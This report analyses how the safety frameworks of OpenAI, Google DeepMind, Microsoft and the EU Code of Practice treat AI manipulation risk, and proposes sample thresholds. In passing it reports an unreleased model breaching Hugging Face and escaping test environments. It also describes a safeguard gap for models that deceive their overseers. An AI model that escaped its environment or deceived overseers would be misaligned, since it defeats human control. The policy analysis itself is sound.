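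OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or below. So even in 2023, OpenAI was willing to release a model that could do the work of an average persuader cheaply and on an enormous scale.

OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion risk. The company found that o1's written arguments were about as persuasive as human ones on the same topics, but no better than those of the top human writers.

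Current models are well beyond the description of Medium, since AI has out-persuaded elite debaters. It is much harder to say whether they would now score High. OpenAI did not define "country-wide change agent", but the phrase suggests someone like the leader of a national movement. Such a person's influence comes from fame, an organisation and a large audience as well as skill in argument, and a 14-minute conversation tests only that skill.

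The Critical level is clearer. It requires a model that can persuade "almost anyone", and no experiment has come near that. The largest effect in the petition experiments was about 20 percentage points. OpenAI called its 2023 thresholds speculative.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the four categories with five criteria, partly inspired by Meta's framework. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five.

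| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat scenario leads to harm that meets the framework's definition of severe |
| Net new | Nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with the tools of 2021 |
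| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it |

The "net new" criterion is easier to meet than it sounds, because a model can meet it by reducing the resources needed to produce a familiar outcome. A model would qualify, for example, if it let five people run a campaign like the Myanmar army's, which took hundreds.

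OpenAI never said which criteria persuasion failed. It wrote only that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The reference to severe harm suggests severity was at least part of the reason. By contrast, OpenAI gave detailed reasons for no longer tracking nuclear weapons: much of the necessary knowledge is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting.

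Without that explanation, it is unclear what would change OpenAI's mind. If OpenAI dropped persuasion because it was too hard to measure, a better test could justify reinstating it. If the reason was that the potential harm was not severe enough, OpenAI would need evidence of greater harm. If the reason was that societies can repair the damage, it would need evidence of cases in which they could not.

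OpenAI moved nuclear weapons, but not persuasion, to a new list of "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The research categories do cover deception and social engineering, which OpenAI had counted under persuasion in 2023, but the framework no longer covers the persuasion of voters and ordinary users.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the category:

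- The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views.
- OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.
- Its investigators look for misuse, including covert influence operations.

According to the framework, OpenAI also supports state legislation on labelling where AI content comes from, and sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for such labels. Labels can help a reader judge whether a photograph is genuine, but they don't help someone who already knows he is talking to a chatbot and trusts it anyway.

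None of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would withhold a model. Under the 2023 rules, a High score would have blocked a release. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, after the change, OpenAI would no longer assess its models for persuasion risk before releasing them.

### Reactions to the removal

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted some of OpenAI's other changes but not this one. He had thought persuasion was one of the best things about the first version, because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. He agreed that many of the problems need a response from society, but denied that this excuses the company. He cited the old Critical level, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. That is a strong example, though it is also the level furthest from anything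 researchers have measured.

Mowshowitz also put the question to OpenAI's own o3 model, which described the company's reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a research category. This is weak evidence, because chatbots tend to lean towards the user's view, but the suggestion is reasonable. A research category commits OpenAI only to studying the threat, developing tests and sharing summaries of its findings where it can, so adding one would have required little of the company while addressing the complaint that persuasion is hard to measure.

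Another post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, raised the separate worry that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. This affects manipulation indirectly, because OpenAI's suggested response to a model that can deceive its overseers applies only if the model also scores High or Critical in a tracked category. A model that was very good at misleading people but mediocre at hacking and biology would trigger no safeguards. The gap matters less for OpenAI's strongest models now that Astra has reached the Critical level for cyber capability.

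Not everyone objected. The anonymous researcher whom Goldman and Kahn quoted was content to leave malicious uses to the terms of service. That view is more convincing for customers who want to keep their accounts, such as a campaign consultant, than for a foreign intelligence service, which can open new accounts when it loses old ones.

### Manipulation in OpenAI's governance framework

When OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the new framework but is still not included in the *Preparedness Framework*.

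OpenAI defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and mentions "this risk tier" without describing any tier.

OpenAI argues that system-level measures such as monitoring after release may suit this risk better than tests before release. The argument has some merit because someone running an influence operation may ask a model only for text that looks harmless, such as a friendly comment, a translation, or a short biography of a journalist who does not exist. An investigator can see the purpose only when many such requests come from linked accounts. Researchers could use a test on volunteers to find out that a model is persuasive, but not who will use it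 or for what.

Monitoring also has limits. It can only catch campaigns that have already started, and the Iranian operation with the invented reporters had already placed stories when OpenAI stopped it. It covers only OpenAI's own systems, so it would miss anyone who used an open-weight model instead. And it shows how people misuse today's models, which is weak evidence of whether the next one will be much more persuasive.

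OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, which it judges by reviewing the tiers for each risk. Manipulation has no tiers, so it is hard to see what finding about manipulation would stop a release.

OpenAI's plan to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework* has not changed any of this so far. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described as rewriting the company's main security document. The announcement followed an unreleased OpenAI model's July breach of the AI model host Hugging Face, and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level. It covers monitoring, alignment and the security of training, but doesn't mention persuasion or manipulation of the public. The closest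 it comes is a concern about models that deceive their developers.

Two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 framework when it classified Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage from training to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by that date, so persuasion was still outside it. Since the rewrite is a response to hacking and escapes from test environments, there is little reason to expect OpenAI to restore persuasion.

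### Google DeepMind's exploratory level

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Flynn, King and Dragan announced Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. They said it applied the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. The level's definition has four parts, each of which narrows it.

| Google DeepMind's words | What they require |
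|---|---|
| "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" | Large, repeatable effects on what people do as well as on what they think |
| "in identified high stakes contexts" | Someone must name the contexts, and the framework contains no list |
| "over the course of interactions with the model" | An exchange with the model, so a single AI-written article would not seem to count |
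| "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | More harm than in a world without generative AI, with no figure for "severe" |

The level refers to expected harm, so a model could arguably reach it by adding a small chance of an enormous disaster. That supports including manipulation, but nobody can measure such a chance well enough to apply the level with confidence.

The third phrase distinguishes Google DeepMind's definition from OpenAI's. Google DeepMind is concerned with persuasion in conversation, while OpenAI's examples are mostly campaigns aimed at public opinion. A thousand fake news articles written by a model would fit OpenAI's definition but probably not Google DeepMind's. A model that persuaded bank staff, one by one, to release money would fit Google DeepMind's more easily than OpenAI's. Both would cover a swarm of AI personas that changed voters' minds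 through private messages.

Google DeepMind also classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that someone must be exploiting the model to cause harm. Jaswant Singh Chail's companion chatbot encouraged him without anyone intending it to, so a case like his would fall outside the definition even on a far larger scale.

Google DeepMind at first recommended Security Level 2, on a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, for the weights of a model that reached its capability level for manipulation. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, raised the recommendation to "2+" for manipulation, cyberattack and weapons, adding measures such as background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers. Google DeepMind recommends Level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

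Google DeepMind's only stated reasons for stopping at security level 2+ for manipulation are that the harm is slower and that society has defences against it. For weapons and cyberattack, it also considers who might steal the model. It doesn't do this for manipulation, although governments are the most likely users of a stolen propaganda system and the extra measures in 2+ are designed to stop insiders and non-state attackers. In the company's defence, a government that wanted such a system could much more easily adapt an open-weight model.

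Before release, a model that reaches the level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. In judging this, Google DeepMind regards the added risk of its own release as low if other public models are about as capable and have few safeguards. For persuasion, this condition may already be easy to meet, because researchers have used some extra training to make a small open-weight model as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. OpenAI has a similar clause for the risks it tracks, but promises to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the developer it compares itself with.

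Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which identify models that could do significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind set them for weapons and for models that might escape human control, and said it might add others. It set none for manipulation, even though much of the evidence on manipulation concerns harm of about that severity. The update did not reword the manipulation level, which the company still calls exploratory, but it did replace the exploratory approach to misaligned models with firmer rules.

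### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI presents its governance framework as the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires, which is probably why it covers the same four risks.

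The Code's description is broader than either company's. It covers strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, especially in long exchanges or in ways that people cannot easily detect. The targets can be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A forged conversation that misled one general would therefore count, whereas OpenAI's examples are all campaigns.

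The Code lets companies that sign it set their own thresholds for each risk, including how persuasive a model must be before it needs extra safeguards. It also asks them to evaluate their models for the four risks and monitor them after release. OpenAI's preference for monitoring over testing does not fit well with the request for evaluations, though the company can fairly say that nobody yet knows what a good test would be.

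| Document | Status of manipulation | What it covers | Threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, 2023 | Tracked, as persuasion | Changing beliefs or actions through model-written content, including conversation | High: matches a "country-wide change agent" | No release at High, no further development at Critical |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Removed | Only deception and social engineering, in research categories | None | Usage rules and investigations of misuse |
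| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | Listed, exploratory | Mainly coordinated campaigns | None | Monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025 and 2026 | Critical Capability Level, exploratory | Misuse of a model that changes beliefs and behaviour through interaction | Substantial effects in high-stakes contexts, with severe expected harm | Safety case before release, and Security Level 2+ since April 2026 |
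| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | One of four named risks | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or key decision-makers | Each company sets its own | Evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards |

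## The threshold a manipulation risk should have to cross

The EU's Code of Practice lets each company set its own threshold for manipulation, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has published a numerical one. A threshold has to establish that manipulation is dangerous enough to need special rules and give developers a way to judge when a particular model is dangerous enough to trigger them.

### Five questions about a risk

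The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, names four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. With OpenAI's requirement of measurability added, they give five questions:

- How large could the harm be?
- How much would AI add to what people can already do?
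- Can someone name the path from the model to the harm?
- Can a developer measure something before release that tracks the danger?
- Would the harm come too fast to stop, or be impossible to undo?

There is a good case for treating measurability separately, because the other four questions are about how dangerous a risk is, while measurability only determines whether a test of the model can give a warning. If a risk meets the other four criteria but a company cannot measure it, the company should study it and rely on other safeguards, roughly as OpenAI does with the dangers in its research categories.

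Britain's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites, has a reasonable threshold for the size of the harm. Under it, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. The figure of 1,000 deaths lies between California's 50 and OpenAI's "thousands".

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that safety evaluations rarely measure uplift, but Google DeepMind has a practical way to estimate it for cyberattacks. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how researchers took more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, asked experts what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of that cost AI could remove. For manipulation, the researchers instead started from a list of possible harms and concentrated on the areas that internal experts judged "least remote". They could apply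 the cyberattack method to past propaganda campaigns. They would probably find that AI could have saved a lot of money on the Myanmar army's Facebook operation and hardly any on RTLM.

Measurability is the hardest requirement to meet, because a test of persuasion needs human volunteers. Simulated volunteers are not a good substitute, since the model that Akbulut and colleagues tested used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. Even tests on real people usually last minutes, so they may miss harm that builds up over months.

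### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. American aviation rules, for instance, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold, the kind used in most safety frameworks, depends only on what the model can do.

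Risk thresholds allow comparisons between very different dangers. A one in 1,000 chance of a massacre that kills 10,000 people and a one in 100,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million both come to 10 expected deaths. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies that set capability thresholds without comparing risks this way may accept far more risk in one domain than in another, giving autonomy and persuasion as examples. They also think companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm and neglected how likely that is.

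The drawback of risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

An invented example shows how this would work for manipulation. Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most 10 expected deaths a year by helping attackers deceive laboratory suppliers. It estimates that attackers make 100 serious attempts a year, and that one successful deception in 500 leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Each success then adds two expected deaths, so the model may add at most five successes a year. With 100 attempts a year, the capability threshold is a rise of five percentage points in the success rate.

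If attackers now succeed 20% of the time, a test would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect a rise of that size reliably. But if one deception in 50 leads to an attack, which is no less plausible, the threshold falls to half a percentage point and the test needs about 100,000 people per group. An error in the risk estimate that nobody could detect would therefore make the test infeasible. This is a strong reason to let such estimates inform a threshold without determining it.

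The form of a risk threshold also affects whether it covers diffuse harm. A company can limit total expected deaths or, as regulators more often do, set separate limits for events of different sizes. The 240 deaths a year in the invented example of separate chatbot-inspired attacks would far exceed a total limit of 10 a year. But if the separate limits covered only events that killed at least 50 people, the attacks would break none of them.

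### Applying the questions to five routes

The table applies the questions to the five main ways AI manipulation might cause a catastrophe. The word in brackets shows how much confidence the evidence justifies.

| Route | Large enough? | Does AI add much? | Nameable path? | Measurable before release? | Fast or irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda for mass killing | Yes (high) | Little for most governments, perhaps more for armed groups (low) | Yes (high) | No (high) | Yes (high) |
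| Swung election | Only through what the winner does (low) | Little for outside campaigns, perhaps much for an assistant's operator (medium) | Yes to a changed result, weak beyond it (medium) | Partly (medium) | Only if the winner ends elections or starts a war (medium) |
| Radicalised individuals | Not through separate attacks (high) | Unknown | Yes (medium) | No (high) | Deaths are permanent but build up slowly (medium) |
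| Recruited agents | Not on the record so far (medium) | Little for hired recruits, more for deceived ones (low) | Yes (high) | Partly (medium) | Depends on the attack (medium) |
| Step in another attack | Yes (high) | Much where deception is the bottleneck (medium) | Yes (high) | Yes for phishing, not yet for other steps (medium) | Usually (medium) |

Propaganda for mass killing has the strongest historical evidence of severity, but it cannot be tested ethically. Ignoring it for that reason would be a mistake, though a capability threshold may not be the best defence. The danger depends mostly on who controls the AI assistant and whether its users have other sources of news. A company can address this by refusing to let a government rewrite its assistant's answers, whatever the model scores on a persuasion test.

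A swung election is easier to study, but much depends on how many voters the system reaches, and a developer cannot learn that from a laboratory test. A swung election is also too small to cross the threshold unless political harm counts as a harm in its own right.

Attacks by radicalised individuals are too small to meet the threshold as long as they are separate. A single system that led thousands of people to attack together would meet it, although nothing like this has happened. Before release, developers cannot ethically test whether a system could do this.

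Recruited agents have not caused mass casualties in four years of Russian sabotage, so on present evidence this route also fails the size test. It could pass if recruits had access to much deadlier means, but manipulation would then be a step in another attack. Using manipulation this way comes closest to passing every test, because the weapon or cyberattack would cause the severe harm and researchers can test deception on harmless substitutes.

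A rule like OpenAI's, which requires a risk to meet every criterion, makes it hard for risks with thin evidence to qualify. If a company were 70% sure that a risk met each of the five criteria, and the judgements were independent, it would be only 17% sure that the risk met all of them. That may be too little to justify delaying a release, but it is easily enough to justify research on a danger that could kill thousands of people.

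### Whether the criteria were built for weapons

A fair criticism of the criteria is that they suit weapons better than persuasion. The Frontier Model Forum lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and advanced autonomous behaviour as the domains on which its members are converging, and leaves out manipulation. It says frameworks suit dangers that people in different countries recognise, some of which international law already covers, while views of other AI risks may vary by culture.

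People in different countries disagree about whether a foreign-funded political campaign is interference or free speech, but hardly any government would publicly defend inciting a massacre or tricking a laboratory into mailing plague bacteria. Cultural disagreement is therefore a good reason to be careful with elections, but a poor reason to exclude the other routes to catastrophe.

Manipulation is excluded for some reason other than its death toll, since the Rwandan genocide killed more people than any threshold in use requires. Official definitions of catastrophe can also cover more than deaths and money. The Forum quotes the US emergency agency FEMA, whose definition includes extraordinary disruption that severely affects "national morale, and/or government functions".

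The measurability criterion is more biased towards weapons, because researchers have no harmless test that can stand in for persuading someone to kill. Better substitutes might solve this problem, and so would a rule that a risk too hard to measure still gets a budget and someone responsible for it. Lowering the severity threshold would not solve it.

### Whether a vague domain dilutes attention

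A safety team has limited time and could spend all of it on a domain that nobody can define. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high severity threshold.

Testing costs little money. If each of the 10,101 participants in Akbulut and colleagues' studies took half an hour and earned £12 an hour, their wages came to about £60,000. The attention of the senior staff who decide on a release is scarcer, and the only evidence on whether manipulation testing diverts it from other risks is anecdotal. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind assessed manipulation alongside four other areas and still flagged that the model had reached the warning level for cyberattack.

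Vagueness creates a different problem, because an entry without a threshold cannot stop a release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its name with OpenAI's, added harmful manipulation in an update that followed the EU's Code and the new state laws. Microsoft describes four levels of risk for weapons, cyberattack and autonomy. For manipulation, it says only that it is researching how to evaluate models and what risk to accept. A company can then truthfully say that it tracks manipulation even though no result would make it delay a model. A narrower and more precise entry would fix this and take up less attention.

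### Four ways to handle the risk

The simplest design leaves manipulation to usage rules and monitoring, as OpenAI does. The best argument for it is that the harm depends on who uses a model, on whom and at what scale, which a company can see only after release. Koessler and colleagues make the general point that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. The best argument against this design is that it never requires a company to hold a model back. Monitoring also fails when the operator is the one manipulating people.

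A second design gives manipulation its own capability threshold, as Google DeepMind does. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly assesses persuasion and manipulation as one of seven risk areas. The main advantage is that someone has to test each new model, which builds a record that would show a sudden jump. This design can also cover cases where manipulated people kill with ordinary weapons, which no other domain would count. However, a single score may mislead, because success in one subject hardly predicts success in another. A model that is good at talking people out of conspiracy theories would also score high, so a developer would not want to remove the ability altogether.

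Companies can instead count manipulation inside other domains. Microsoft partly does this, since its cyber scale includes phishing and social engineering. This avoids counting the same deaths twice, and it replaces a vague question about persuasion with a practical one about whether a particular lie would work. But it misses the standalone route and can undervalue deception within a domain. Microsoft mentions phishing and social engineering at its Medium level, which allows release under its ordinary rules, and its examples of the High level are mostly about finding software flaws and writing malware.

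The last design sets a separate threshold for political harm, such as a number of person-years of lost self-government. It is the only design under which a bloodless dictatorship would count as a disaster. But a company would have to forecast how a country's politics would go and decide which side's persuasion was illegitimate. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, and their argument is especially strong here. A government could also abuse the threshold by calling its opponents' messages manipulation, so a court or an independent regulator should apply it.

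The best approach seems to combine the designs, with deception tests inside the weapons and cyber domains, a narrow threshold for the standalone route, and monitoring for risks that fall below both. Legislators should set the political threshold, because no company could apply it credibly to its own product.

### Two sample thresholds

A usable threshold names the people on whom the model works, the act, the comparison and the size of the difference. Two sentences could cover most of the danger:

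1. With its safeguards switched off, the model gets at least five percentage points more gatekeepers to break a security rule than skilled human deceivers do.
2. After a month of daily conversations with the model, at least five percentage points more people than in a control group give up a day's pay for a cause that they had refused to give to at the start.

Gatekeepers here means staff who control dangerous materials, important computer systems or large payments. Employers already send their own staff fake phishing emails, so a similar test with the staff's consent would be realistic and ethical. In the test of sacrifice, researchers could return the money afterwards. Both five-point figures are only starting points, as the invented supplier example shows.

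Crossing either line would not prove that a model is too dangerous to release. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of threshold, applied in sequence. The first identifies a capability that could enable extreme harm, and the second is used to decide whether safeguards make release acceptable. Both lines are of the first kind. The sacrifice test in particular relies on the unproven assumption that a model able to get someone to give up a day's pay is closer to being able to start a killing.

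The nearest evidence on the gatekeeper threshold is the 2024 phishing experiment. AI-written emails did as well as the experts' emails and 42 points better than ordinary spam. So the model did not cross the threshold when compared with skilled deceivers, but would have crossed it easily when compared with unskilled ones. Comparing it with skilled deceivers makes sense while only capable groups can carry out the rest of an attack, since such groups can usually write a good email. If AI made the technical steps easy for novices, unskilled deceivers would be the right comparison.

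No published experiment matches the sacrifice threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 got people to give an extra 21 pence to charity after one conversation. That is far less than a day's pay, and the result does not show what a month of conversations would do.

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than the comparison without AI, showed no significant uplift over earlier models, and stayed below the warning level for the company's threshold. The lack of significant uplift over earlier models is weak reassurance, because five generations that each gained two points would add ten points without any single step looking alarming. Google DeepMind's threshold avoids this problem by measuring added harm against a world without generative AI. Published assessments also lag behind the models people use. Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, and in late July 2026 Google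 DeepMind's safety page listed no framework report on a newer model. Goldman and Kahn reported that in 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion before release.

On this evidence, nobody can say whether the strongest current models would cross either threshold. In its framework reports, Google DeepMind labels a model "cannot rule out" when the evidence leaves open whether it has reached a threshold, and applies safeguards accordingly. A developer that did the same for manipulation today would have to restrict almost every model, because nobody has run the tests. A fairer rule would give developers until their next major release to run them, and treat the thresholds as crossed if they did not.
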